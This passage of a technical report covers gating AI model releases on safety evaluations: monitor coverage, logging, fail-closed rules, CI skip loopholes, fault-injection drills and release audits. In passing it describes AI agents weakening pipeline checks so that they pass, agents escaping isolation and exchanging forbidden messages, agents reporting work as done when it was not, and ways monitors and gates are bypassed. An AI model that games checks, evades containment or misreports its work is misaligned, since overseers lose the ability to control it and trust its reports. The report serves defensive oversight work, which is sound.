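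The paper illustrates the rule with two invented logs of a payments agent, each with three risky steps. The monitor scored all three steps in the first log, so coverage is 1.0 and the run passes. In the second log it scored only one, so coverage is 0.333 and the run fails. The software lists the two unscored steps, a money transfer and a record deletion. Both logs identify a monitor, so a check that looked only for the monitor's name would have accepted both. Such gaps can arise when a monitor checks only a sample of steps, or reads the log after the run has finished.

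By design, the rule does not measure whether the monitor's scores were right. A monitor that gave every step a score of zero would have full coverage. Solozobov cites MonitoringBench, a test of monitors in which a monitor based on Claude Opus 4.5 caught 94.9% of one set of attacks but only 60.3% of a harder set. Coverage also depends on the developer's list of risky tools. If the developer removed transfers and deletions from the list, the failing log would have one risky step, which the monitor scored, and coverage would rise to 100%. Because the rule covers only steps in the log, it can't detect an item that never ran, so a verifier has to check item coverage as well.

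The proposal is sensible, but Solozobov demonstrates it only on logs made for the purpose. These logs show how the software applies the rule, but not how often real evaluations would fail it.

### What every run must log

A verifier can calculate these measures only if the evaluation program saves the necessary information while it runs. Solozobov's software also checks logs for twelve kinds of evidence, including the exact model version, the items in scope, the identity of the scorer, and errors and retries. It scores each kind 1 if present, 0.5 if partial and 0 if missing, then averages the scores. A real Inspect log scored 0.667, and two public logs of AI agents at work scored 0.458 each. None of the three logs fully identified the model version. The list is Solozobov's own, and the paper doesn't test it. An average can also hide the absence of something essential, just as the 95% figure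 hid the missing oversight items.

The following fields are a reasonable minimum for a safety evaluation that supports a release:

| What the run logs | What a verifier can check with it |
|---|---|
| Run number, start and finish times, and final status | Whether other runs exist, and whether this one finished before the release |
| Digest of the served system's manifest, at the start and end | Whether the run tested the released version throughout |
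| Digests of the questions and scoring program, and the dated version of any grader model | Whether someone shortened or changed the evaluation |
| Identifiers of all the items the policy requires | The number to divide by |
| For each item, the answer, the outcome, the reason for it and the number of retries | Which scores are valid, and whether errors became verdicts |
| Settings for limits, errors, retries and refusals | Which items the program could skip, drop or run again |
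| For tests of agents, every step, the monitor's identity, what it saw and its score | Monitor coverage |

Answers to the biology questions may be dangerous, so the developer can keep them in restricted storage and put only their digests in the main log.

Before it sends the first question, the program should log every required item as "not run", then update each entry as the run proceeds. Items that the run never reaches then stay visible, and the counts for each outcome always add up to the number of required items. For the 1,000 harmful requests, the log would show 600 scored items and 400 errors. If a log for the 200 cyber items shows 120 scores and 10 errors, the verifier should ask what happened to the other 70.

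## How the release gate treats missing, skipped and failed results

The release gate has to act on what the log records. Otherwise, a release can go ahead even when 400 of 1,000 requests ended in errors. The gate therefore needs a rule for every possible outcome, including those that leave no result.

### From records to a decision

Suppose the invented developer proposes candidate 8f3a61, a weight update that requires all four evaluations. The gate could work through these steps:

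1. Compute the manifest's digest from the files it is about to publish, and look up in the written policy which evaluations this kind of change requires.
2. Fetch every record for that digest, including runs that started and never finished.
3. Check each record's signature, and check that the signer is the system assigned to that evaluation.
4. Check that the record is recent enough and that nobody has withdrawn it.
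5. Check that every required item has a valid score.
6. Compare the result with the limit.
7. Allow the release if every required evaluation has passed steps 3 to 6. Otherwise block it, and escalate any case that the policy leaves to people. Log the decision and the reasons either way.

The gate checks the score late in the sequence so that a good score can't make up for a missing signature or 80 missing items. Escalating means the candidate stays blocked until a named person decides. If the release goes ahead whenever that person doesn't reply by a deadline, the gate only delays the release.

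For the cyber evaluation, the possible outcomes might be:

| Result | What the gate finds | Decision | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | A signed, recent record with 200 of 200 items and a score within the limit | Allow, if the other three also passed | Publish the version with this digest |
| Failed | A complete record with a score outside the limit | Block and escalate | Change the candidate or strengthen its safeguards, then evaluate the new version |
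| Missing | No record for this digest | Block | Run the evaluation |
| Skipped | A note that the pipeline chose not to run it | Block, unless the written policy exempts this kind of change | Run it, and find the rule that skipped it |
| Timed out | A start entry and 120 scored items, but no finish | Block | Run the other 80 items, and escalate after a second timeout |
| Stale | A good record that is older than the policy allows | Block | Run the evaluation again |
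| Errored | A crash, or items that ended in errors | Block | Repair the fault and run the affected items again |

### Failing closed

Two simple rules for a gate sound almost the same:

```
Rule A: block if any required evaluation failed; otherwise allow
Rule B: allow if every required evaluation passed; otherwise block
```

Rules A and B give the same result in the first two rows of the table. In the other five, Rule A allows the release and Rule B blocks it. A gate that follows Rule B fails closed, meaning it blocks the release when evidence is missing, incomplete or unreadable.

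The gate's own program can also crash or lose its connection to the record store. The gate should fail closed in these cases too, so the servers should load only versions with a permit signed by the gate. While the gate is down, it can't issue permits, and no new version reaches users until somebody repairs it.

Of the seven results, only "failed" counts as evidence against the model. Jarmak separates the health of the verifying system (whether it ran reliably, and on the right artifact) from the quality of its judgment. The gate can do this by storing the state of the run and the verdict in separate fields. A crashed cyber run would then be recorded as "errored" with "no verdict", which is enough to block the release. If the developer counted crashes as failures, its records would show models failing tests that never finished. Staff would also learn that a red result usually means a broken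 server, and might assume the same when a model really fails.

### Skipped checks on GitHub and GitLab

Many teams use the merge controls in GitHub or GitLab as gates, and some of these controls let an edit through when a test didn't run. On GitHub, a team can list status checks, which are results posted by automated jobs, that must succeed before anyone merges an edit into a protected branch of the code. According to GitHub's *Troubleshooting required status checks*, three results count as successful: success, skipped and neutral. The effect of a skip depends on its cause:

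| What happened | What GitHub does |
|---|---|
| A filter on file locations, a filter on branches or a commit message skipped the whole workflow | Leaves the check "Pending" and blocks the merge |
| A condition skipped one job inside a workflow that ran | Reports "Success" |
| The job depended on another job, which failed | Skips the job, which may not block the merge |

The last row is especially dangerous for evaluations. Suppose one job starts a server for the candidate and a second job runs the cyber evaluation on it. If the server doesn't start, GitHub skips the evaluation, and if only the second job is on the required list, the merge can go ahead without it. GitHub advises adding the condition `always()` to jobs that depend on another job, so they run even after an earlier failure. The evaluation job must then report a failure itself when it finds no server.

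Counting skips as successes is sensible for much ordinary software, because correcting a typo in the manual shouldn't require waiting for a compiler test. *Status Checks for Skipped Jobs in GitHub App Integration* explains that CircleCI, which runs automated jobs for GitHub users, had planned to report skipped jobs as successes. The company decided to report nothing instead, partly because teams could otherwise bypass required checks. A merge stays blocked while a required check has no reported status.

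GitHub also offers rough equivalents of two of the gate's steps. A check must pass on the latest commit (saved edit), and a team can require the result to come from a particular app. But a commit identifies only the code in the repository. If the weights are stored separately, an engineer can replace them without creating a new commit, and the old passing result will still apply.

GitLab's *Merge when pipeline succeeds* explains that in version 16, the "Pipelines must succeed" setting blocks a merge when the pipeline is skipped or when there is no pipeline, so the gate fails closed. It did not always do so. The bug report *"Pipelines must succeed" checkbox is ignored if CI is skipped* gives steps for getting around the rule. The developer changes the test so that it must fail and puts "[skip ci]" in the commit message, and the merge button still appears.

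GitLab stopped treating skipped pipelines as successful, but its *Add setting to allow merge on skipped pipeline* later introduced an option to restore that behaviour. One person with the Maintainer role can turn it on, so a verifier should check both the settings and the history of changes to them.

A team can also get a pass from the wrong pipeline. If a change starts both a pipeline for its branch and one for the proposed merge, GitLab 16 checks only the merge pipeline, and accepts an older success there even if the branch pipeline has failed more recently. GitLab's *Auto-merge* warns that failing code can get through if the merge pipeline contains fewer jobs, so the evaluation has to be in that pipeline.

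Two other common features can have the same effect. GitLab lets engineers mark a job `allow_failure`, so the pipeline passes with a warning even if the job fails. This suits an experimental test, but it makes a safety evaluation advisory. Build tools also often save time by caching, which reuses a stored result when a job's inputs look unchanged. If the tool compares only the weights, it will return the harmful-requests result for 8f3a61 when someone proposes 21be5c, the version with the edited system prompt. A cached result is safe to use only if the tool compares the whole manifest and the evaluation's own files. Even then, the gate should read the digest in the original record rather than rely on the green tick.

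### Tying approval to one request

A digest shows which version an approval covers but not what the developer approved it for. Suppose the developer approves version 8f3a61 for a one-day trial with 1% of users. An engineer could later present the same approval for a general release, and the digest would match.

*Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, June 2026) proposes a remedy called intent binding. The paper concerns consequential actions by AI agents, and software deployment is one of its two examples. An agent first declares what it intends to do. A central program, the hub, then issues a random identifier for that one request and lists the facts it needs. For a deployment, three independent services report on the tests, the code review and the security scan. Each service signs its findings together with the identifier and an expiry time.

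The hub checks the signatures, identifiers and expiry times, in that order, and then checks whether any required statement is missing. It then combines the findings and applies a fixed rule, which in the example requires passing tests, at least 80% code coverage, two approvals, no unresolved comments and no serious security weaknesses. The hub refuses requests by default. An approval issued for one request can't be used for another, even if the software is identical.

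The scheme needs some changes before a developer could use it for model releases. The example's signed test result doesn't contain a digest of the software tested, so the statement would have to include both the request's identifier and the manifest's digest. "Complete" in the scheme means every required statement has arrived, so the gate would still have to check item coverage.

Timing is a bigger problem because Salfeld-Nebgen assumes each service can gather fresh evidence for every request, but a biology evaluation may finish weeks before anybody asks to release the model. The evaluation system could instead sign a short confirmation when the request arrives. The confirmation would name the request and the existing record, and state that nobody has withdrawn the result. The record might be valid for 90 days and the confirmation for ten minutes.

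A score expires even though the weights can't change without changing the digest, because someone may later find a mistake in the scoring program or a new way around the model's refusals. Expiry limits how long a developer can rely on an outdated result, but as the paper acknowledges, a fact can still change between the check and the action. The files can change in that interval too, so the gate should publish the exact files it checked, not whatever is in a named folder a minute later.

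### Rules, overrides and separation of duties

Anyone who can edit the release gate's rules can weaken it. Separation of duties reduces this risk by ensuring that no one can complete a sensitive task alone. At the invented developer, the team that wants the release shouldn't hold the evaluation system's signing key, set the limits or approve exceptions. A change to the limits should need two approvals from outside that team and should apply only to candidates whose evaluations haven't started. Otherwise somebody could raise the limit for harmful requests from 20 to 30 after seeing a result of 25.

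Emergencies still happen, and if the gate has no official override, people may build an unofficial one. Each override should produce a signed record of the version's digest, the requirement waived, the reason, the two approvers, the expiry time and the evaluation that must follow. The records should still list the missing evaluation as "missing", with the override beside it. An auditor can then count overrides, and a rise from one a year to one a month would suggest that the gate no longer does much to control releases.

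When an override expires, the system should go back to the last version that passed. OpenAI needed about 24 hours to restore the earlier GPT-4o safely in April 2025, so if an override lasts 48 hours, staff must start the rollback after 24 hours unless the evaluation has passed by then. Rollbacks also need an exception to the expiry rule for evaluation records. Without one, the gate could block a safe version because its record was 91 days old, and leave users with the faulty one.

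### AI agents that edit the pipeline

AI agents now write much of the code that these controls are supposed to check. Kainan and Hershman cite Google's chief executive, who said in April 2026 that AI generates 75% of the company's new code, which engineers then approve. An agent told to fix a failing pipeline can repair the fault, but it can also mark the evaluation as allowed to fail, add a condition that skips it, or keep a cached result valid for longer. All of these make the pipeline pass, and the agent could choose the quickest one without any bad intent.

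Kainan and Hershman argue that the decision to accept, reject or escalate should be made on the delivery platform, out of the agent's reach, and that a missing or unverifiable record shouldn't pass. Their employer, JFrog, sells such platforms, and their paper describes the components without reporting any use in practice. But their argument doesn't depend on the product, because a misbehaving agent can affect instructions and filters inside the software that runs it. Kainan and Hershman point to the OpenAI agents that got around their isolation in July 2026 and broke into systems at the AI company Hugging Face. Those agents exchanged forbidden messages through an internal copy of Artifactory, a program for storing software files. A store of evaluation records would need protection from the same kind of misuse.

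A gate also shouldn't accept an agent's own report that the work is done. Jarmak describes 1,750 trials of coding agents on 50 tasks, in which one model submitted work every time but solved only 44% of the tasks according to an outside check. In Salfeld-Nebgen's design, the agent can collect and deliver signed statements but can't forge them because it has none of the keys. At the invented developer, an agent could likewise propose edits to the gate for people to approve, but it would have no signing keys and no permission to change the rules or write to the servers.

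Outsiders can attack a release pipeline through the software it depends on. Cesarano and Monperrus report that in early 2026 attackers used a compromised package in the release pipeline of LiteLLM, an open-source tool for connecting to AI models, to publish a version that stole passwords and keys. This is another reason to run the gate separately, with very few outside packages.

### Concerns that did not block GPT-4o

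When OpenAI was preparing its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, for example, testers' concerns had no defined effect on the release. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, despite its good test results. They hadn't specifically identified sycophancy, and some were more worried about the model's tone and style. OpenAI says it then had to decide whether to withhold the update based on these subjective impressions alone. It launched the update, and later called this "the wrong call".

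These facts come from OpenAI's own account of its mistake, so there is little reason to doubt that testers raised concerns and that the company launched anyway. OpenAI doesn't say in the account how many testers objected or how strongly. It does show that the people in charge knew about the concerns, so the failure was one of judgment as well as procedure. The testers' impressions were advisory under Jarmak's distinction between an advisory review, which can record a rejection while the release stays possible, and an effective gate, where a rejection changes what can happen next.

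OpenAI has since promised to approve the model's behaviour explicitly at each launch. It will treat problems with deception, reliability or personality, among others, as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and the measurements look good.

That could produce many false alarms. The newsletter Interconnects notes that odd models are common during development, that a developer may check hundreds of signals before a release, and that relying on qualitative judgment feels risky. A reasonable compromise is to let any assigned tester file a concern that blocks the release until a named person outside the product team answers it in writing. The tester wouldn't have a veto, but the people who wanted to launch would have to explain why the concern was wrong or acceptable. This might not have stopped the GPT-4o update, but it would have left a dated record of who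 answered the concern and their reasoning.

### A test in India without the board's approval

In other cases, the gate exists but people bypass it. Microsoft says that it and OpenAI set up the processes for a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021 to review the most capable models before they are first released or used in other products. In 2022, Microsoft tested a new version of Bing in India. According to a New York Times report republished by the NZ Herald, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo said he was told that Microsoft hadn't obtained the board's approval first. Some OpenAI employees believed that this version of Bing contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released.

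Kokotajlo's account was second-hand, and Microsoft at first denied it. But two members of the US Congress, Warren and Trahan (2024), wrote to Altman that Microsoft had since admitted using an early version of GPT-4 in India before safety approval. Their letter relies on the newspaper's reporting. With Microsoft's admission, the bypass is well supported, although none of these accounts shows that the test harmed anyone.

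Evidently, Microsoft was supposed to get the board's approval, but its servers could run the model without it. The test also resembles the invented developer's experiments on 1% of users, which skipped every evaluation. Staff may not think of a small trial as a release, even though the people in it are using the model.

Warren and Trahan asked OpenAI to list every time a product had bypassed its safety procedures, describe the circumstances that would permit a bypass, and supply a flowchart showing who could veto a release and who could overrule them. A developer with a working gate could answer all three requests from its decision log and written rules.

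Without such records, even a company's directors have to rely on what executives tell them. Courthouse News' *AI safety gets spotlight in Musk OpenAI feud* reports testimony from Tasha McCauley, a former OpenAI director, that Altman once told the board three variants of ChatGPT had gone through the safety board, when only one had. Her testimony is one side's account, but a list of digests and signed approvals would have let the board check the claim in minutes.

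### The cost of false blocks

A strict gate will sometimes hold back a version that was fine. Suppose each evaluation run at the invented developer has a 5% chance of stopping because of an infrastructure fault. Under its trigger table, about five of the year's 40 releases would be blocked at least once for this reason. If the pipeline automatically repeats any run that ends without a verdict, and the second attempt fails independently of the first, there would be about one such block every three or four years. A long outage would stop both attempts, so blocks would be more frequent than that, but avoiding this kind of false block mostly takes computing time.

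Chance also produces false blocks. A candidate that gives harmful answers to 1.5% of requests is within a 2% limit, but a gate that blocks at 20 failures in 1,000 requests will block it about 12% of the time. Letting staff repeat the test until the candidate passes would make the limit meaningless. A better rule, written in advance, would be to test a failed candidate once more on a larger set, say 4,000 new requests with a block at 80 failures, and treat that result as final. The chance of falsely blocking the 1.5% candidate would drop to about 0.1%. A candidate with a true rate of 2.5% would pass about 14% of the time, compared with 13% under the single test.

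Expert testing is much harder to repeat. The Sun Journal reported in 2024 that OpenAI scheduled human evaluators in several cities for the original GPT-4o launch, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. An OpenAI representative said the company's leaders had also agreed to launch an earlier version that the team had already tested if the evaluations found anything alarming. Having this fallback makes blocking a release much less disruptive, because the launch can keep its date and testers are under less pressure to find nothing.

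The harm from delaying a release depends on what users have in the meantime. Waiting a day for a missing cyber result does little harm if their current model passed its evaluations, but if that model is dangerous and the candidate fixes it, every hour of delay leaves people exposed. The gate should therefore allow immediate rollbacks, and a temporary override for an urgent fix when there is no good version to go back to. The case for blocking an ordinary release with a missing, skipped or errored result is strong, since the developer can usually get the evidence by running the test.

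## Testing the gate with deliberate faults

A release gate that has allowed every candidate may be working perfectly or may be unable to block anything. If all 40 of the invented developer's candidates were good, either gate would leave the same record, so the developer can't tell from the record which one it has.

A year without a block can't raise confidence that the gate works, and it should lower that confidence if some candidates were bad. Suppose the gate ought to block one candidate in 20 on average. A working gate would then let all 40 of the year's candidates through only about 13% of the time, while a gate that can't block always would. Somebody who began the year 90% sure that the gate worked should end it only 54% sure.

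Even if a gate has blocked a real release, that is evidence about only one kind of fault. A gate that stopped a model with a bad score may still allow a model with no score. The direct way to find out is to submit releases with deliberate faults and see whether the gate blocks them.

### Mutation testing

Software engineers check their tests this way through mutation testing. A tool makes one small change to a program, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus, and runs the tests on the changed copy, called a mutant. If any test fails, the tests have caught the mutant. If they all pass, the mutant has survived, and the tests would probably miss a similar mistake by a programmer. The mutation score is the share of mutants that the tests catch.

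Suppose the invented developer's gate contains this rule for harmful requests:

```
if harmful_answers >= 20:
    block(candidate)
else:
    allow(candidate)
```

The rule has two tests. One checks that a candidate with 12 harmful answers passes, and the other checks that a candidate with 25 is blocked. The tool makes four mutants of the rule. A test fails when the tool changes 20 to 200, deletes the call to `block`, or turns `>=` into `<`. Both tests still pass when it turns `>=` into `>`, because that mutant behaves differently only at exactly 20 harmful answers. The tests catch three of the four mutants, so the mutation score is 75%. The engineer can catch the fourth by adding a test with exactly 20 harmful answers.

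Some survivors are harmless. Changing `>= 20` to `> 19` makes no difference when the program counts whole answers, so no test could catch it. Someone has to check whether each survivor matters.

In *Interface Mutation*, Delamaro, Maldonado and Mathur (2001) adapted the method to integration testing by placing the defects at the calls between components. In the release software, an interface mutant might call the biology evaluation twice and never call the cyber evaluation, or discard the returned record. The researchers put errors into `sort`, a standard Unix program, and compared test sets designed to catch interface mutants with random test sets of the same size. In most cases, the interface mutation sets were better at revealing the errors. Results from one small program are weak evidence, but the method suits release pipelines.

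### Code that tests run but don't check

A more drastic kind of mutation deletes a whole block of code. A method is a named block of code that does one job. In 2016 Niedermayr and colleagues coined the term "pseudo-tested" for a method that the tests run but that an engineer could empty without making any test fail.

Vera-Pérez, Danglot and colleagues (2018), in *A Comprehensive Study of Pseudo-tested Methods*, repeated the research on 21 open-source Java projects. Their tool emptied one method at a time and reran the project's tests. If a method had to return a value, the tool made copies that each returned a fixed value, such as "true" in one and "false" in another. The study left out trivial methods and any that the tests never ran.

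Of the remaining 28,808 methods, 2,540 (9%) were pseudo-tested. The share ranged from 1% to 46% across projects. Niedermayr's team had found 6% to 53%, using a slightly different set of changes and including outdated methods.

Several of the cases are easy to imagine in a release gate:

- Apache Commons IO has code that copies data to two outputs, and its test checked only that the outputs matched. With the copying code gone, both were empty, so they still matched. A gate that compares the digest in a record with the candidate's digest could make the same mistake if both fields are blank.
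- In Apache Commons Collections, some methods are supposed to refuse an operation by raising an error. The test accepted the error if it came, but also passed if nothing happened. A test written this way would pass a gate that never refuses anything. The researchers fixed it with one line that makes the test fail if the program gets past the forbidden operation.
- In jsoup, a library for reading web pages, the tests caught all 69 small mutants in one method because each mutant crashed the program. But when the tool emptied the whole method, nothing crashed and every test passed.

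The jsoup case shows that code can get a perfect mutation score even if the tests would still pass without it. Testers should therefore delete whole checks as well as make small edits.

Vera-Pérez and colleagues reviewed 101 pseudo-tested methods with the developers of three projects, who thought only 30 were worth more testing. Skipping further tests is reasonable for a method that words an error message, but few parts of a release gate are that unimportant. The gate's developer can replace each check in turn with code that always returns "true" and confirm that at least one test fails each time.

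### Ten faults for the release gate

A drill applies the same idea to the whole gate, using seeded faults, which are defects that the tester plants on purpose. The tester starts with a harmless dummy candidate that has four good records and confirms that the gate allows it. Otherwise, a gate that blocks everything would get a perfect result. The tester then plants one fault at a time. At the invented developer, the drill might go like this:

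| Seeded fault | How the tester plants it | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation call removed | Delete the line that starts the cyber evaluation | Blocked: no cyber record |
| Job skipped | Give the biology job a condition that is never true | Blocked: biology skipped |
| Time-out | Pause the cyber run after 120 items until its time limit passes | Blocked: 120 of 200 items |
| Empty item list | Point the oversight evaluation at an empty file | Blocked: 0 of 100 items |
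| Stale result | Supply a 91-day-old record when the policy allows 90 days | Blocked: record too old |
| Wrong digest | Supply a good record for the previous version | Blocked: no record for this version |
| Failing score | Script the dummy to give 25 harmful answers | Blocked: over the limit |
| Grader errors | Make the grader model send unreadable replies for 400 of the 1,000 harmful requests | **Allowed**: the program marks all 400 answers harmless |
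| Unauthorised signer | Sign a good record with an ordinary engineer's key | Blocked: signer not on the list |
| Emergency release route | Send a candidate with no records through the emergency command | **Allowed**: the command never calls the gate |

The tester also has to check that the gate blocked each candidate for the right reason. If the record store was offline during the wrong-digest trial, the tester can't tell from the block how the gate handles digests and should repeat the trial.

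The gate blocked eight of the ten candidates, but that 80% means very little because it depends on which faults the tester chose. Adding ten more candidates with failing scores would raise it to 90% without any improvement in the gate. The 80% also doesn't estimate the chance that the gate will stop the next real fault, because the tester didn't pick the ten at random from faults that occur in practice.

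The two faults that the gate missed matter much more, because each could let an untested model reach users. The emergency command would let through a candidate with all nine of the other faults. Anyone who wants to avoid the gate needs only that command, and staff with no such intention will use it in a busy week. The grader fault can happen without anyone doing anything wrong. Every answer that the grader fails to read counts as harmless, so a worse outage makes the candidate look safer.

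After fixing both, the developer should look for similar faults, such as other errors that turn into verdicts or routes that bypass the gate. The tester should then repeat all ten trials, since a repair can break another check. Blocking all ten would show only that the gate catches those ten faults, so the list should grow, ideally with faults from real incidents.

### A known-bad model as a positive control

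Laboratories often check a test by running it on a positive control, a sample known to contain what the test should detect. If the control tests negative, something is wrong with the test. For a release process, the positive control can be a model that the developer knows misbehaves.

Suppose the invented developer trains a small model to comply with about 30% of harmful requests. People first grade its answers by hand, so that the expected score doesn't depend on the grader being checked. The model then goes through the pipeline like any other candidate, with the real questions, grader and gate. A known-bad model tests the evaluation and the gate together better than the scripted dummy in the ten-fault drill did, because it writes its own answers instead of giving stock ones that a grader could easily recognize.

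The tester writes down the expected result in advance, here 270 to 330 harmful answers out of 1,000, and uses both the score and the decision to find the fault:

| Harmful answers recorded | Decision | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | Blocked | Evaluation and gate both worked on this model |
| 300 | Allowed | The gate ignored a failing score |
| 5 | Allowed | The evaluation tested the wrong model, or its grader missed nearly all the harmful answers |
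| 60 | Blocked | The gate worked, but the evaluation missed most of the harmful answers |

The last result is easy to overlook because the model was bad enough for the gate to block it anyway. Testing with a model that bad also provides little evidence about subtler problems. A second model that complies with 4% of harmful requests, twice the limit, would be a harder test. It would stay below 20 failures by chance less than once in 1,000 runs.

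AI developers have used misbehaving models to check other safeguards. The talk *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic* describes models that the company's researchers built to reason about how to fool their own training. The researchers tried to train these models to be helpful, honest and harmless. They could tell that the training had failed because they already knew what the models were like.

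OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes another example. The company had paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after it took unwanted actions. OpenAI then tested its new monitoring by replaying a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and the company judged all the missed ones to be low severity. This is a sensible positive control for a monitor, though the set was small and OpenAI graded the results itself. The replay didn't test whether a release gate would block the model.

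### Running drills safely

Developers should not train a model to design weapons just to test the gate. A dummy program that looks up the correct answers will get an alarming score on the biology evaluation but can't help anyone build a weapon, although the developer has to protect the answer key. The model that complies with harmful requests should be too small to give useful help, and should stay on an isolated machine between drills.

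Most drills should run with the final step disabled, so that the program that normally publishes a version only logs the instruction to publish. The tester should use a copy of the pipeline to test faults in the pipeline itself, such as a deleted evaluation call, because a real candidate could go through a damaged production pipeline during the drill. The tester can try an old record, a wrong signature or a failing score on the production gate, because these faults affect only the dummy candidate.

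Disabling the final step means the test can't show whether the servers enforce the gate's decision. Industrial safety tests have similar gaps. HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, notes that engineers can't test some components, such as canisters of explosion-suppressing powder, without destroying them, and can't test others in the usual way while the plant is running.

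An AI developer can close the gap in its own testing by occasionally running a drill on the production route. The final release step stays on, but the dummy model answers every question with "This is a test" and is available to only one staff account, so no customer sees it if the gate wrongly lets it through. The emergency route also needs drills like this, because ordinary releases don't show how it works.

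Production drills need the same secrecy as the harmless trial changes described earlier. The gate shouldn't be able to recognize a drill either, so the list of drill digests has to stay somewhere the gate can't read. Afterwards, the tester removes the faults, confirms that the gate allows the faultless dummy again, and labels the drill's records so that nobody mistakes them for evidence about a real release.

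### How often to test the gate

Industrial plants have long had to deal with safety equipment that breaks silently. For example, a valve that closes when a storage tank is about to overflow may not need to move for years, so nobody notices if it sticks. The international standards IEC 61508, for electronic safety systems, and IEC 61511, for the process industries, address this problem with proof tests. *Proof Testing… A key performance indicator for designers and end users* (Green and Bell, 2017) quotes IEC 61511's definition of a proof test as a periodic test "to detect dangerous hidden failures" so that engineers can repair them.

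The same mathematics can help a developer decide how often to test its release gate. Suppose the gate breaks at an average rate of λ times a year, and the developer tests it every T years. The gate works just after each test. If breakages happen at random, the chance that it still works after a time t is e^(−λt), so the chance that it is broken is 1 − e^(−λt). Averaging that chance over the whole interval gives the share of time that the gate is broken without anyone knowing:

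(1/T) ∫₀ᵀ (1 − e^(−λt)) dt = 1 − (1 − e^(−λT))/(λT)

Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Chapter 8. Calculation of PFD using RBD*, call this average the mean fractional downtime. If the gate breaks once every two years on average, λ is 0.5, and the results for the invented developer are:

| Time between tests | Share of time broken | Days a year | Releases affected, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 21.3% | 78 | 8.5 |
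| Three months | 6.0% | 22 | 2.4 |
| One month | 2.1% | 7.5 | 0.8 |
| One day | 0.07% | 0.25 | 0.03 |

Engineers often use the simpler formula λT/2, because a breakage happens on average about halfway between two tests. Green and Bell derive it for cases where λT is below 0.1. It gives 6.25% for quarterly tests, which is close enough, but 25% for yearly tests, which is too high.

The full formula also assumes that breakages are equally likely at any time, that nothing reveals them between tests, and that every test finds any breakage, which staff then repair immediately. Release software doesn't fit the first assumption well, since it tends to break when somebody edits it or a program it depends on. The developer should therefore run the drill after every such edit as well as on a schedule.

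The rate of 0.5 is invented, and a developer with only one gate would need years to estimate its own. If every test over two years finds the gate working, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5 breakages a year, at the 95% confidence level.

Tests also miss some faults. Gabriel, Menck and Hildebrandt (2016), in *Pfd formulae considering imperfect proof tests*, call the assumption that proof tests reveal every hidden failure "overly optimistic" for many applications. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Chapter 11. Imperfect Proof-Testing*, adjust for this by assuming that failures a test can't reveal last longer on average. Suppose the quarterly drill can find 90% of breakages, and the other 10% remain until a more thorough drill every two years. The gate would then be broken about 10% of the time instead of 6%, and the breakages that the quarterly drill can't find would account for nearly half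 of that time. If the quarterly drill leaves out the emergency route, for example, running the drill more often won't reveal faults in that route.

HSE's *Appendix 3 Partial Proof Testing Example* limits the λT/2 formula to equipment that has to act no more than once a year. A gate that decides on 40 versions a year exceeds that limit, so its developer can use these figures to choose a test interval but not to claim a safety rating under IEC 61508.

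### Drills that AI developers have reported

A brief search, mostly of OpenAI's publications, found no AI developer or safety institute that reports testing its release gate with deliberate faults. Some may do it privately.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an early version of the company's policy on severe risks, said its Preparedness team "will also manage safety drills". Maginative's *OpenAI Outlines “Preparedness Framework” to Systematically Track and Mitigate AI Safety Risks* described these as simulations of safety incidents and rapid responses. Such drills could test how quickly staff withdraw a dangerous model, but not whether the gate would have stopped its release.

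After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it is investing in automation that uses its own models to continuously test the boundaries of its research environment against simulated attacks. This is similar to a gate drill because it deliberately challenges a barrier to see whether it holds, but these barriers are meant to contain models during research. Developers could use the same automation to test their release gates. They could publish the date of each drill, the faults they planted and how many got through, keeping the details private until they had fixed the weaknesses.

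## Auditing past releases against evaluation records

An auditor can compare the past year's releases with the evaluation records, which accountants would call a reconciliation, to check whether the versions users received were evaluated. Drills can't show this because they only test whether the gate blocks the faults that testers thought to plant.

### Type 1 and Type 2 reports

Companies that handle other firms' data often hire an auditor to produce a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) report on how well they protect that data. According to Wolters Kluwer (2022), a Type 1 report covers a single date, while a Type 2 report covers a period, usually six to 12 months. For a Type 1 report, the auditor checks that the controls are well designed and in place, and for a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether they work in practice.

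The US Department of Labor's *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022) lists the parts of a Type 2 report: a description of the system, management's written statement that the controls were well designed and worked throughout the period, the auditor's opinion on that statement, and the auditor's tests and their results.

Suppose an auditor visits the invented developer on 31 December. For a Type 1 report, the auditor could read the policy, inspect the gate's program and follow one release through it, so a gate that staff switched on the day before might well pass. For a Type 2 report, the auditor has to look at releases from the whole year. Wolf & Company's *Type 1 vs. Type 2 SOC Reports* advises readers to ask why a company offers only a Type 1 report.

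An AI company can get a clean SOC 2 report of either type without running its safety evaluations. SOC 2 reports cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy, none of which requires testing a model for dangerous capabilities. But the SOC 2 auditing method would also work for safety evaluations.

In one example of a Type 2 test from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, the auditor samples employees who have left the company and checks that their access was revoked on time. The sample comes from the list of leavers, not the list of revocations, so it can include people whose accounts nobody closed.

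### Starting from the releases

Release audits also have to start from the right list. The hypothetical developer files the required records for each version it evaluates as a set, and at the end of the year it has 34 complete sets. The auditor looks up each set's digest in the serving log, which lists the versions that the servers ran and when. All 34 match a version that users received.

This perfect result shows that the records belong to real releases, but it can't reveal a version that nobody evaluated, because that version has no record to look up.

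The auditor then works in the other direction. The serving log lists 40 versions, and six of them have no complete set of records. Release coverage is the share of served versions for which the developer had every required record, complete and accepted, before release. Here it is 34 ÷ 40, or 85%. The breakdown by type of change is more revealing:

| Type of change | Versions served | With complete records | Release coverage |
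|---|---|---|---|
| New model | 6 | 6 | 100% |
| Weight update | 14 | 14 | 100% |
| System prompt | 12 | 9 | 75% |
| Safety classifier | 5 | 5 | 100% |
| Routing | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| All versions | 40 | 34 | 85% |

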